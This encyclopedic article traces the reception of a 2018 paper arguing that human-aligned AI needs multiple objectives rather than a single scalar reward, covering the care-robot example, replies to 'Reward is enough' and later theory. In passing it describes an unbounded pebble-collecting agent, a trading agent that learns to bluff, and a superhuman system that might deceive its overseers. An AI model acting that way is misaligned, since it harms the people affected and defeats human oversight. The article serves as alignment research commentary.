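# Reception and influence of "Human-Aligned Artificial Intelligence Is a Multiobjective Problem", co-authored by Jane Mummery

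## What the 2018 paper argued

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems serve human interests. Much of it deals with agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. The goal has to be in a form the agent can calculate with, and the standard form is a utility function, which gives each outcome or action a number for how desirable it is. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time, is usually similar. After each step the system receives one number, called a scalar reward, and its designers have to fit everything they care about into that number.

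*Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018), published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, argued against combining an AI system's goals into a single number. People want several things from an AI system at once, and those things conflict. The paper argued that a system that simply adds them up will handle some of the conflicts badly. It proposed keeping the goals separate, as a list, and choosing actions by a rule that takes the whole list into account.

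The paper has five authors. The first three, Peter Vamplew, Richard Dazeley and Cameron Foale, came from the learning-agents group at Federation University Australia. Sally Firmin is fourth and Jane Mummery last. Mummery, a philosopher, worked in the university's Faculty of Education and Arts. According to the biographical note in Mummery and Rodan's *Imagining New Human-Animal Futures in Australia* (2022), she had been a lecturer and then senior lecturer in philosophy at Federation and Edith Cowan universities, and was by then an adjunct senior research fellow at Federation. Her research concerns the ethics and politics of everyday life, including activism and relations between humans and animals. All five authors signed the whole argument, including both the ethics and the algorithms.

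The origin of the technical side is easier to trace. Vamplew specialises in multiobjective reinforcement learning (MORL), according to his Federation University profile page, *Professor Peter Vamplew*. MORL replaces the scalar reward with a vector reward, which is a list with one number per objective. The same page lists a Founders Pledge grant of $126,500 to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley for work on MORL and AI safety from 2023 to 2026, so three of the five co-authors were still pursuing the idea years later.

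### From rules to utility functions

The paper starts from existing frameworks for keeping AI systems beneficial, which drew on ethics, law, military practice, AI safety research and social norms. Vamplew and colleagues argued that all of them require a decision-maker to balance several factors that may conflict. For example, the law of war requires weighing a target's military value against the harm to civilians, and a safety rule against side effects can interfere with the machine's task. Even an ethical theory based on a single value, such as human welfare, has to account for the welfare of many people who want different things.

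The next step turns each factor into a utility function. A prohibition can become a function that returns 1 when the agent keeps the rule and 0 when it breaks it. A duty to help can return a higher number the more help the agent gives. None of this requires anyone to decide which ethical theory is correct, because the function only scores actions against a standard that somebody else has chosen. (A strict believer in duties might reply that scoring a duty already distorts it, since scores invite trade-offs. Keeping the duty's score in a column of its own at least leaves room for a rule that never trades it away.)

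Once an agent has a utility function, the textbook way to act on it is maximum expected utility (MEU). For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total. The procedure needs one utility per outcome, so designers who start with four utility functions must first merge them. The usual way to do so is linear weighting: multiply each objective by a fixed weight and add the results. With two objectives and a weight w between 0 and 1, the merged score is

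w × (first objective) + (1 − w) × (second objective).

If the agent gives too little weight to the first objective, the designer can raise w, but some sensible choices do not score highest at any value of w.

### The care robot

The paper illustrated this with a robot that looks after a patient and has to balance the patient's compliance with treatment against the patient's autonomy. It presented the case as a graph without numbers, so the numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose the robot can insist until the patient gives in (a1), leave the decision entirely to the patient (a2), or remind and persuade the patient, then back off (a3). The last three columns give the merged score for three values of w, the weight on compliance.

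| Option | Compliance | Autonomy | w = 0.50 | w = 0.67 | w = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, insist | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| a2, leave alone | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| a3, persuade | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Many people would want a3. It gets more compliance than leaving the patient alone, and it does not override the patient's wishes as a1 does. It is also on the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another. Compared with a3, a1 does better on compliance but worse on autonomy, and a2 does the opposite.

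Yet a3, the compromise, never gets the highest score. Its merged score is 0.7w + 0.5(1 − w), or 0.5 + 0.2w. The score of a1 is w, so a3 beats a1 only if w is below 0.625. The score of a2 is 1 − 0.5w, so a3 beats a2 only if w is above 0.714, and w can't meet both conditions. As the designer raises w from zero, the robot leaves the patient alone until w reaches two thirds, then switches to insisting.

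Plotting the options with compliance on the horizontal axis and autonomy on the vertical axis shows why. At a compliance of 0.7, the straight line from a1 to a2 passes through an autonomy of 0.6. Option a3 has an autonomy of only 0.5, so it lies below the line. Choosing by a weighted sum is like sliding a straight edge in from the far top right, at an angle set by the weights, and taking the first option it touches. At any angle, the edge touches a1 or a2 before it reaches a3.

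The five authors cited Das and Dennis's *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (1997), an article on optimisation, for the proof. Engineers often generate a Pareto front by running a weighted sum repeatedly with different weights. Das and Dennis explained geometrically why this method reaches every part of the front only when the curve is convex, which in the robot's case means it bulges outward with no dents.

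The failure therefore depends on the options' scores. If a3 had an autonomy of 0.65 instead of 0.5, it would rise above the line, and any weight between about 0.64 and 0.68 would select it. The case against linear weighting thus depends on how often real options fall into dents, and on whether people want the options that do. Someone could defend a2 on the ground that full autonomy is worth a modest loss of compliance. The paper argues only that no weight will produce a3 for a designer who wants it, not that a3 is the right care for the patient.

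### Keeping the list

In their alternative, multiobjective maximum expected utility (MOMEU), the agent keeps its utilities as a vector and picks an action with a rule that may be non-linear rather than a weighted sum.

One such rule is thresholded lexicographic ordering. The designer ranks the objectives and sets a minimum level for the first. The agent meets that minimum and then maximises the next objective. If autonomy comes first with a minimum of 0.5, the rule excludes a1. Options a2 and a3 both pass, and a3 has the higher compliance, so the robot chooses a3 and persuades the patient. A threshold is also easier to discuss with a nurse or a regulator than a weight of 0.67, because people can debate the least say a patient should have.

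The robot's choice depends heavily on the threshold, though. The robot leaves the patient alone if the minimum is raised to 0.6 and insists if it is dropped to zero. The cutoff is also sharp: an option with full compliance and an autonomy of 0.49 would lose to a3, a result few people would choose on reflection. Vamplew and colleagues did not say whether the patient, the family, the hospital, the manufacturer or someone else should set these minimums. That is a large omission in an argument about human interests, because much of the ethical disagreement is now about how to choose that one setting.

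Another rule, maximin, suits questions of fairness. It selects the option whose worst-scoring objective, or worst-off person, does best. Suppose an agent can bring two people benefits of (9, 1), (1, 9) or (4, 4). A weighted sum will never select the even split, because under any pair of weights that add up to one, the better of the two lopsided options scores at least 5 and the even split scores 4. Maximin selects the even split because its minimum is 4, while the minimum of each lopsided option is 1. In the care-robot case, however, maximin produces a tie between a2 and a3, because the lower score of each is 0.5.

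Maximin also shows that the argument was open to challenge, because the minimum of two numbers is itself a single number. The weighted sum fails in these examples, but whether every kind of single reward would fail is a further mathematical question.

### What else separate objectives could do

The five authors had several other uses in mind, and most of them depend on the vector staying visible after the designers have finished.

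A designer who folds a penalty for damaging side effects into a single reward has to tune it against the reward for the task. A penalty of 10 for breaking furniture will restrain a cleaning robot that earns 5 for each room, but it is too small to protect the furniture if the same robot gets a new job that earns 50. If avoiding damage is a separate objective with its own limit, the designer can keep that limit for the new task and replace only the main goal.

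The main goal can have a ceiling too. An agent that gains from every additional unit of output always has a reason to produce more, even to extremes nobody intended. With a cap, output beyond a sufficient level adds no value, and the agent chooses what to do next based on its other objectives. This is a weaker argument for vectors than the care robot example, because a designer can also cap one term inside a sum. With a separate objective, however, the cap does not depend on how the other terms are scaled.

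The proposal for handling mistakes in the utility functions themselves is more unusual. Several teams could independently write a utility function for the same purpose, and the agent could discard the outliers. If five teams score a dangerous action at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and, by mistake, 50, the average is above 10. An agent that averages the scores would rate the action highly, while one that discards the 50 would not. The safeguard assumes that designers' errors are independent, which is doubtful. Teams with the same training and blind spots will tend to make the same mistake, and if most of them do, the agent could discard the correct score as an outlier.

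Preferences also change. A patient who accepted firm reminders after an operation may want more say a month later. If the robot has learned only from one merged reward, its designers may have to merge the objectives again and retrain it. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. Multi-policy learning avoids this retraining by learning a set of policies for different trade-offs and choosing among them later, so the robot could move from a3 to a2 when the patient asks.

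Vamplew and colleagues reviewed existing multiobjective methods and identified how these might contribute to aligned systems, but they reported no experiments. In 2018 they based the proposal on a geometric argument and worked reasoning.

### The footnote about memory

One technical drawback, mentioned in a footnote, is that an agent with a non-linear rule may need a record of the utility it has already collected. An agent with an ordinary summed reward doesn't need this record, because 5 more units are worth the same whatever came before. But under maximin, 5 more units of autonomy may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on how much the agent has already secured.

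Vamplew and Foale, two of the paper's five authors, returned to the point in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) with a very small example. An agent first receives either (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal chance. It then chooses between an action that gives (4, 0) and one that gives (0, 4). The aim is to make the smaller of the two totals as large as possible in every run. An agent that remembers its first reward picks the opposite one and ends with (4, 4), so it scores 4 every time. An agent that sees only its present situation has to guess. Half of its runs end at (8, 0) or (0, 8), which score 0, so its average score is 2.

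The requirement matters less if only averages count. An agent that tosses a coin at the second step collects 4 of each objective on average, so the rule looks satisfied when applied to the averages of many runs. A single run can still end at (8, 0), however, which anyone who depends on the second objective would object to. Vamplew and Foale noted that the need for memory can also arise when scoring by averages, and that it disappears in some special cases, such as when rewards come only on the final step. The care robot is one of these cases because it makes only one decision.

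The usual remedy is to add a running total of past rewards to what the agent observes. Vamplew and Foale pointed out that the agent must then keep receiving rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning, a consequence they said earlier work had missed. A conventional agent with a fixed policy in an unchanging environment doesn't need them. Providing rewards is easy in a video game, since the game that trained the agent can still supply them, but it can be expensive for a physical robot. Researchers have trained robots to fold clothes and handle fluids using thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors to measure success, equipment that a conventional robot no longer needs once it is deployed.

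Vamplew and Foale suggested using a learned reward model, which predicts the reward for each step from examples seen in training, but this only partly solves the problem. In the small example, the model would learn to predict (2, 2) for the first step, the average of two rewards, although the agent never receives (2, 2). The agent would have to guess again, and its average score would return to 2. If a different route offered a certain (3, 3), an agent without access to real rewards should take it and settle for 3. They therefore advised developers to train the agent on the model's predictions from the start if they know that rewards will be missing later.

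The care robot has the same difficulty once it makes more than one decision. To keep a patient's autonomy above a minimum over a week, it has to track how often it has overruled the patient, so something in the home must keep measuring or estimating autonomy for as long as the robot is there.

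## Use in surveys and in the reply to "Reward is enough"

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 84 works citing the 2018 paper in April 2026. A work that mentions the paper in a footnote counts the same as one that builds on its argument. For example, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, mention it in a footnote on the history of the phrase "AI alignment". They trace the phrase to about 2016 and list the 2018 paper among the works in which academics and industry researchers then adopted it.

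Their subject is close to the paper's, since they argue that people use "alignment" for aims that can conflict. For example, training a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable, but people who worry about AI systems seizing control may object because the training also makes the model more capable. But they cite the 2018 paper in the footnote only as evidence of how the term spread.

Other writers cite the 2018 paper for the claim in its title. Ben Smith, Roland Pihlakas and Robert Klassert do so in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a post on an AI safety forum, before discussing ways to combine several objectives. Two longer works, a guide to multiobjective reinforcement learning and a reply to four researchers at the AI company DeepMind, use its argument more. Co-authors of the 2018 paper helped write both, so neither is good evidence that it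 persuaded outsiders.

### Five objections to a hand-tuned reward

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) is for people who already know ordinary reinforcement learning. Vamplew and Dazeley are among its 18 authors. It opens by criticising the usual way of handling several goals, in which designers assign a reward or penalty to each kind of event, train the agent, look at what it does and adjust the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. For a dam with a power station, they might reward electricity generation, penalise water shortages on farms and penalise floods much more heavily.

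Hayes and colleagues raised five objections. One is that designers see only the policies that their own trial rewards produce, so they may miss a much better policy.

The method also leaves the decision to the wrong people. A government should decide how much flood risk is worth accepting for more electricity, but in practice an engineer does so by choosing numbers. The engineer can't easily predict the effect of those numbers, since doubling the reward for electricity does not necessarily double the amount produced.

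A third objection is that a scalar reward limits how well an agent can explain its decisions. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase when it could have swerved. An agent trained on a scalar reward can show its owner only that swerving would have lowered its expected value by, say, 3.451. An agent with separate objectives could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then work out whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or estimated it correctly but gave it too much importance, two faults that need different repairs.

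The fourth objection is that some preferences do not fit a reward that simply adds up over time. The fifth, which the 2018 paper had also raised, is that preferences change.

Hayes and colleagues first cite the 2018 paper under the fourth objection, with one other work, for the narrow claim that a single reward may be difficult or impossible to design when several people should receive fair outcomes. They return to it much later, at the end of a passage on human-aligned agents, where they adopt its main argument. Their version is a little milder than the paper's title because they call multiobjective agents "a suitable mechanism" for human-aligned AI, which leaves room for others.

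They compare two studies of a wet clutch as evidence that hand-tuning has a drawback. In both, a controller has to move a piston so that the clutch engages quickly and smoothly. The first study used one reward that covered both aims implicitly, and its results were acceptable. The second tried several utility functions with various settings and found better policies. This supports the complaint about blind searching. It is weaker evidence against scoring with a single number, because each of those utility functions also gives a single score, and the gain came from trying more of them.

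Hayes and colleagues also note that a linear weighted sum, with prices as the weights, is usually right when every objective is a quantity of something to buy or sell on an open market.

### Learning many policies at once

Multi-policy learning is the guide's main solution to blind searching and changing preferences. Designers can either run an ordinary learning method repeatedly with different weights or use a method that develops many policies together.

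Hayes and colleagues tried both on a simulated dam. The dam has to supply water downstream without holding so much that land upstream floods. On average, too little water flows in to meet demand, and keeping a reserve raises the flood risk. They first trained an ordinary method 30 times, drawing the weights at random from the whole range. Despite the varied weights, most of the resulting policies scored nearly the same, at about −1.0 for flooding and −10.7 for water supply.

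The multiobjective version needed one training run of 30 rounds, with 50 policies in each. Its policies were much more varied, and in the last round 48 of the 50 came reasonably close to the best trade-offs found. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vector rewards, because only the multiobjective method gave policies explicit credit for differing from one another, and some of the variety must come from that.

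When a learning system offers a person several policies, the scores it gives them are estimates, so the person may choose one whose score is too high. Hayes and colleagues therefore advised testing every policy separately before anyone chooses. They also warned that methods that work for two or three objectives may work poorly with more, and they cited a study that lists 17 objectives for the purchase of a tank.

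### The claim that one reward is enough

In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, all prominent in reinforcement learning, published *Reward is enough* in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed that all the abilities that make up intelligence serve the single goal of maximising reward. To maximise how long it survives, for instance, a squirrel needs to perceive, remember and learn. On this view, those abilities develop because they help to earn the reward, and none needs a separate goal. They also presented the idea as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's.

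The reward in "Reward is enough" is a scalar, but the paper also considers the multiobjective alternative. It says a single signal can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. It treats multiobjective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions do not usually carry over to other problems. It argues that a solution to the general problem, which it takes to be maximising cumulative reward, would also cover the special cases.

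In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues kept the idea of reward maximisation but rejected the claim that a scalar reward is enough. Three of the twelve authors, Vamplew, Dazeley and Foale, had also co-written the 2018 paper, and nine had worked on the guide. Vamplew and colleagues repeated the point that linear weighting cannot reach some good compromises. They added that no single number can represent a strict lexicographic ordering, in which any gain on the first objective outranks every possible gain on the second.

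They also reversed the argument about generality, arguing that the scalar problem is the special case. A scalar reward is a vector with one entry, so an agent built for vectors can handle it unchanged. Converting a vector to a scalar loses information. With equal weights, for example, rewards of (5, 1) and (1, 5) both become 3, and an agent that receives only the 3 cannot tell which objective had the higher reward.

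The mathematics is right, but the two sides mean different things by "general". Silver and his co-authors meant that one method, maximising a total, would work for any goal that someone can express as a reward. An agent with a vector reward still needs a rule for choosing between (5, 1) and (1, 5). The vector doesn't supply that rule, but it leaves the choice open for longer.

That delay matters most when circumstances change. In the reply's example, fuel becomes much more expensive after a self-driving car has learned from a single reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. That car has to learn again, while a car that had used multi-policy learning could switch immediately to a policy that saves fuel. Vamplew and colleagues could support this point with their opponents' description of intelligence as "a flexible ability to achieve goals".

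### Abilities and animal motives

Silver and his co-authors had listed seven abilities that reward could produce. In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues conceded that a scalar reward is sufficient for two of them, imitation and the acquisition of knowledge. They also accepted that agents maximising a single reward can develop a language, since agents had already done so in experiments.

"Scalar reward is not enough" argues that the fuller human use of language, such as persuading someone today while keeping their trust next year, is far more likely to come from several objectives than from one. It offers no experiment to support this, and an agent with one long-term reward could also protect a listener's trust because it will need the listener again.

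Their argument from social life is more technical. In ordinary game theory, where each player's payoff is one number, there is always a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. When payoffs are vectors, there may be no such equilibrium. This shows that the two kinds of problem differ, but losing the guarantee of an equilibrium is not an advantage of using vectors.

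Vamplew and colleagues argued that evolution has produced vector rewards, as one would expect if they are so useful. Animals have separate drives for food, water, social contact and sex. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Even salt has several signals, from taste receptors, the gut and detectors that track the concentration of the blood. A region at the front of the brain may convert different rewards to something like a common scale, but their relative values shift, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal.

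The biology shows convincingly that animals have many motives, but it is weaker evidence against the scalar hypothesis. A designer can write a single reward that gives food a higher value when the agent is hungry, so changes in the relative value of goals do not rule out a scalar reward. The reply also describes evolution as optimising for a single objective, reproductive fitness. If that objective produced creatures with many drives, a scalar reward might in time produce an agent with many internal goals.

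Vamplew and colleagues recognised this possibility. They answered that the agent would have to alter its own internal structure, and that designers would do better to build in the separate objectives from the start. In the published version, but not the preprint, they add that such practical considerations are no argument against the hypothesis itself, which is theoretical.

### The pebble collector

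Silver and his co-authors described an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry new ones and eventually set up a company. They presented this as an appealing example of broad intelligence growing from a simple reward.

Vamplew and colleagues compared the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. The pebble collector's goal is also unlimited, and nothing in its reward discourages it from interfering with people. They also gave the more ordinary example of software that trades a household's solar power and might find that bluffing in the market lowers the bills. Its reward would favour bluffing even though the owners and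 their neighbours would not accept it.

The reply cites the 2018 paper beside the pebble example, as a source for measures of utility that take account of safety or ethics. A few pages later, it refers readers to the paper for further arguments that human-aligned AI is inherently multiobjective. The reply uses other sources for its mathematics and biology, so the 2018 paper mainly supports the case about alignment.

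Adding objectives would not by itself make the pebble collector safe. The designers would have to think of the right ones, and an agent with a strict limit on harm to people could still strip every beach of pebbles. The reply also mentions agents that aim for a good enough result instead of the highest possible one, a remedy that could work with a single objective.

### Review and adjust

Vamplew and colleagues proposed handling objectives that designers overlook with a review-and-adjust cycle, which the guide had already described. The system first learns a set of policies that suit different utility functions. Someone selects one, the system carries it out, and an overseer reviews the results and the system's explanation of its choice. The overseer can then select another policy without retraining or, if that would not fix the problem, change the objectives.

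Hayes and colleagues gave an example of the deeper kind of change. A city trains an agent to control traffic, with pollution as one of its objectives. Overall pollution looks fine until somebody maps it and finds bad air around a school. The city can then split the objective into one for overall pollution and one for pollution near sensitive places such as schools and hospitals.

Sometimes a system has to act before anyone can review its decision. The reply gives the example of a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products. If the system detects its uncertainty about which trade-off people would want, it can call a responsible person or shut down safely. But if the parrot is flying straight at the production line, the system has to act at once, and its decision has to be judged afterwards.

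The proposal is sensible for a traffic system but harder to carry out for AGI. The first step is to find the best policies under all possible utility functions, and the guide warns that sets of such policies can become too large to compute. The reply also allows the overseer to be a person, another AGI or the same AGI. In the last case, a system that misunderstands what people want would be evaluating its own work.

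Vamplew and colleagues also admitted that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers, or that its reasoning might be too complex for them to follow. They argued that people should attempt oversight anyway, and that separate objectives would make the system more transparent than a single one, but they did not promise that the system would remain manageable.

### A stronger claim in print

In the preprint abstract of *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) called using scalar rewards to develop AGI "undesirable" because of the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. The published abstract called scalar reward "insufficient" for developing human-aligned AGI. The published claim is stronger, because it means that scalar reward will not work rather than only that it is risky, but it applies only to AGI aligned with human interests.

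The revisions added a sentence to the main text making the stronger claim about alignment, and more discussion of how hard rewards are to design, but no experiment or proof that a scalar reward must fail. Elsewhere they made the reply more cautious. The preprint said that none of the brain chemicals it discussed could plausibly act as a universal reward signal. The published version says that the chemicals other than dopamine may ultimately depend on the dopamine system for their power to motivate.

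*Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023), a three-page conference summary, kept the stronger claim. It was too short to include the full article's concessions about imitation and knowledge or its doubts about overseeing superhuman systems, so people who read only the summary get a more confident argument than the article makes.

### Objections on the forum

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley also made the argument on an AI safety forum, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. There they answered a complaint from earlier online discussion that they had attacked a straw man, because the reward-is-enough hypothesis doesn't specify a scalar reward. They pointed out that *Reward is enough* defines reward as a scalar elsewhere in the text. They also wrote that, after a talk they gave in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

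Their post deals more fully than the reply with another objection, that designers could use a single reward without a weighted sum. Suppose an agent should do as well as possible on one objective while reaching a minimum on another. A program outside the agent could track the totals for both objectives, apply the rule when the task ends and give the agent a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues accepted that this is possible but thought it a poor way to train an agent. The agent would get no feedback until the end, which makes learning slow. It might also need a record of past rewards, as the 2018 paper had noted, and if designers supply that record, they might as well let the agent learn from it directly.

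They conceded that slow learning does not contradict the hypothesis, and that a multiobjective agent turns its vector into a single number when it chooses an action. On this account, the dispute is largely about where and when that happens. A multiobjective agent combines its objectives internally, after it has learned about each one, and the rule for combining them can change later without erasing what it learned.

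The post acknowledges that multiobjective methods generally need more computation than single-objective ones, and that the gap grows with the number of objectives. The software was also less mature, because MORL made up less than 1% of research on reinforcement learning. But the three reported from their own work on side effects that, for some problems, tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely had been much harder and slower.

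One commenter asked for something useful that would not follow obviously from splitting a reward into several channels. The reply was that the makers of AGI might well use reinforcement learning whether or not it was the best method, so its rewards should be multiobjective. The reply also recommended MOMEU, the 2018 paper's proposal, as a framework that can incorporate other approaches. Designers could encode several ethical systems as sets of rules, score actions against each and have the agent look for a compromise where the systems conflict. This is useful, but it is close to what the commenter had called obvious, and it leaves open what should count as a good compromise.

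Another commenter agreed with the criticism of *Reward is enough* and suggested that the paper's supporting arguments would work equally well if "reward" were replaced throughout with "the laws of physics", which the commenter took as a sign that they explain very little. The commenter liked the multiobjective approach but was working on models of aligned intelligence that do not depend purely on maximising reward, whether it is one number or several.

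## Does the case against a single number hold?

In the care robot example, no fixed weight selects the compromise of persuading the patient. But the example assumes that each option's single score is a weighted sum, and another formula might select the compromise. It also assumes that the robot never chooses at random. The argument looks weaker if either assumption is dropped. The calculations below test this with the example's illustrative scores. They do not come from Vamplew and colleagues or from a published critic.

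### A formula that picks the compromise

The scores for compliance and autonomy were (1.0, 0) for insisting (a1), (0.5, 1.0) for leaving the patient alone (a2) and (0.7, 0.5) for persuading (a3). Suppose the designer gives the robot this utility function:

10 × min(autonomy, 0.5) + compliance.

The first term counts autonomy only up to 0.5. Option a1 gets 0 + 1.0 = 1, a2 gets 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, and a3 gets 5 + 0.7 = 5.7. A robot that maximises this number chooses a3 and persuades the patient, as it would under thresholded lexicographic ordering with a minimum autonomy of 0.5.

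The match isn't perfect, because an option with full compliance and an autonomy of 0.49 would score 5.9 and beat a3, although the threshold rule excludes it. A designer who wants the exact rule can replace the first term with a flat bonus of 10 for every option that reaches the minimum. A designer can turn any complete ranking of a finite set of options into scores by numbering the options from worst to best. The proof that no numerical score can represent a strict lexicographic ordering requires objectives that vary continuously.

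So the example rules out fixed weights, but not every scalar utility. A supporter of the 2018 paper could fairly answer that the formula is effectively MOMEU, the paper's own proposal, because the designer has to measure autonomy and compliance separately to calculate it.

### The coin flip

Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin for each patient, insisting if it lands heads and leaving the patient alone if it lands tails. Over many patients, compliance averages 0.75 and autonomy averages 0.5. Persuasion (a3) gives 0.7 and 0.5, so the coin toss yields more compliance for the same autonomy, and a3 is no longer on the Pareto front when options are compared by their averages. A designer who applies the threshold rule to averages would also choose the coin toss over persuasion.

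Tossing a biased coin to choose between a1 and a2 can reach any point on the straight line between them, depending on the bias, and a3 was a problem for linear weighting only because it lay below that line. Two of the five authors had already helped publish the general point in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013), which sorted problems partly by whether the user accepts random policies. If the user does, the policies that linear weighting finds are enough, because an agent can mix them to suit any rule that always favours a gain on one objective without loss on another. If the user insists on deterministic policies, which involve no chance, linear weighting can miss the best one.

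Later work agrees. According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), varying the weights can recover the whole Pareto front when policies may be random, but not always when they must be deterministic. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for any rule that strictly rewards improvement, the best policy, judged on averages, is a mixture of deterministic policies from the Pareto front. The mixture needs no more policies than there are objectives, so with two objectives, a weighted random choice between two policies is enough.

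The weights still don't determine the coin's odds, though. At a weight of two thirds on compliance, a1 and a2 tie, and so does every coin that mixes them, including one that always lands on "insist". Something else has to set the odds, such as a minimum average autonomy of 0.5. Linear weighting can identify which actions to mix, but a non-linear rule may still be needed to set the proportions.

### Averaging before or after

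The better reply to the coin flip is that each patient is either overruled or left alone, and none experiences the average of the two. If the designer applies the formula to each outcome and then averages the scores, the coin flip gets (1 + 5.5) / 2 = 3.25, far below the 5.7 for persuasion. If the designer averages the outcomes before applying the formula, the coin flip gets 5 + 0.75 = 5.75 and narrowly wins.

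Researchers call averaging first "scalarised expected returns" and averaging last "expected scalarised returns". *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates averaging last with medical treatment, since a patient weighing a cure against side effects cares about their own result. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, illustrate averaging first with a company that processes large numbers of videos a day and can reasonably judge its servers by average power use, throughput and delay.

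This restores the case for persuasion but weakens the 2018 argument. Scoring each outcome with one number and then averaging is ordinary maximum expected utility (MEU), with a curved utility function instead of a weighted sum. For a single decision, the standard method can therefore avoid leaving the patient to a coin toss.

Mertens and colleagues, who include Vamplew, argue that applying the utility function at only one point is often not enough. In their example, three workers share three jobs that expose them to a toxic substance. A worker's daily dose is the job's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random variation. Harm rises steeply at around 25 units in a day and around 400 in a month.

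The most skilled worker (0.75) would receive about 17.5 units a day on the worst job (70), which is safe on any one day but adds up to 525 over 30 days. The next worker (0.60) could take some shifts, but would receive 28 units each time. The daily limit therefore favours keeping the most skilled worker on the job, while the monthly limit favours rotation. Mertens and colleagues found that judging by the day, the month or the long-run average led to different schedules, and that combining all three led to another. They concluded that existing methods cannot handle such problems properly. A care robot could face the same conflict, because a patient may tolerate one firm reminder but not thirty in a month.

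### What a scalar reward can express

Reinforcement learning systems usually receive a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked when such a reward can replace a multiobjective goal. Their work tests the 2018 paper's claim but does not respond to the paper itself. They cite the 2022 reply to *Reward is enough* but not the 2018 paper, and they contrast the qualitative arguments of Vamplew and colleagues with their own mathematics.

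Skalse and Abate treat a goal as a ranking of all policies, including those that choose actions randomly, based on each policy's average total for each objective. They prove in Theorem 1 that a scalar Markov reward can reproduce this ranking only if some linear weighting of the objectives does too.

The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The average total of any Markov reward, including the reward for each separate objective, is a weighted sum of those frequencies. If the scalar total depends on the policy only through the objectives' totals, it must also be a weighted sum of those totals.

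In the care robot example, maximin on averages gives a1 a score of 0 and a2 a score of 0.5. Randomly choosing a1 a third of the time and a2 otherwise averages 0.67 on both objectives, so it scores 0.67 and beats both. No scalar reward can reproduce that ranking, because the average reward from a random choice between a1 and a2 always lies between their individual rewards.

Skalse and Abate applied the theorem to four rules. LexMax is strict lexicographic ordering, MaxMin is maximin, and ConSat closely matches the threshold rule in the 2018 paper. MaxSat counts how many objectives reach their minimum. No scalar reward can represent any of the four, apart from a few trivial cases.

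| Rule | When a scalar reward can still work |
|---|---|
| LexMax | The objectives that matter rank policies identically or in exactly opposite ways |
| MaxMin | The same objective is lowest under every policy |
| ConSat | Every policy meets the minimum, none exceeds it, or both objectives rank policies identically |
| MaxSat | All policies reach the same minimums |

This doesn't contradict the formula that selected persuasion, because the formula scores the outcome of a single decision, whereas the theorem covers rankings of policies by their averages. Skalse and Abate also proved a result about whole histories, or complete sequences of situations and actions. Under ordinary discounting, if two Markov rewards rank every possible history the same way, their totals can differ only by a change of scale and a constant. A designer therefore can't generally reshape a reward to make an agent cautious,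 for example so that it prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing.

Tasks that branch like a tree and then end are an exception, and the robot's single choice is one such task. But the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to use this exception, and the resulting reward may not work elsewhere.

### One good policy or a full ranking

Skalse and Abate note that a scalar reward can always make one chosen policy optimal, provided the policy is deterministic and doesn't change over time. The designer gives 0 for the chosen action in each situation and −1 for anything else. The care robot would get 0 for persuading (a3) and −1 for insisting or leaving the patient alone. The claim that no weight produces a3 therefore does not extend to rewards in general.

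They regard this as a trivial success, with some justification. The designer has to know the right behaviour already, which removes much of the reason for using reinforcement learning. Learning systems also rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies sensibly too. But their theorem rules out only an exact match. They leave open how much worse an agent would do with the closest scalar approximation, which may matter more to an engineer.

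The trick also fails for random policies. If flipping a fair coin to choose between two actions is optimal under a scalar reward, each action is also optimal on its own, so no scalar reward can make the coin flip the only optimal policy.

Other definitions of a goal fall between one policy and a complete ranking. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies and a partial ranking of histories. For each, they found goals that no Markov reward can express and gave efficient methods for finding a suitable reward when one exists. Two of their co-authors, Singh and Precup, also co-wrote *Reward is enough* that year.

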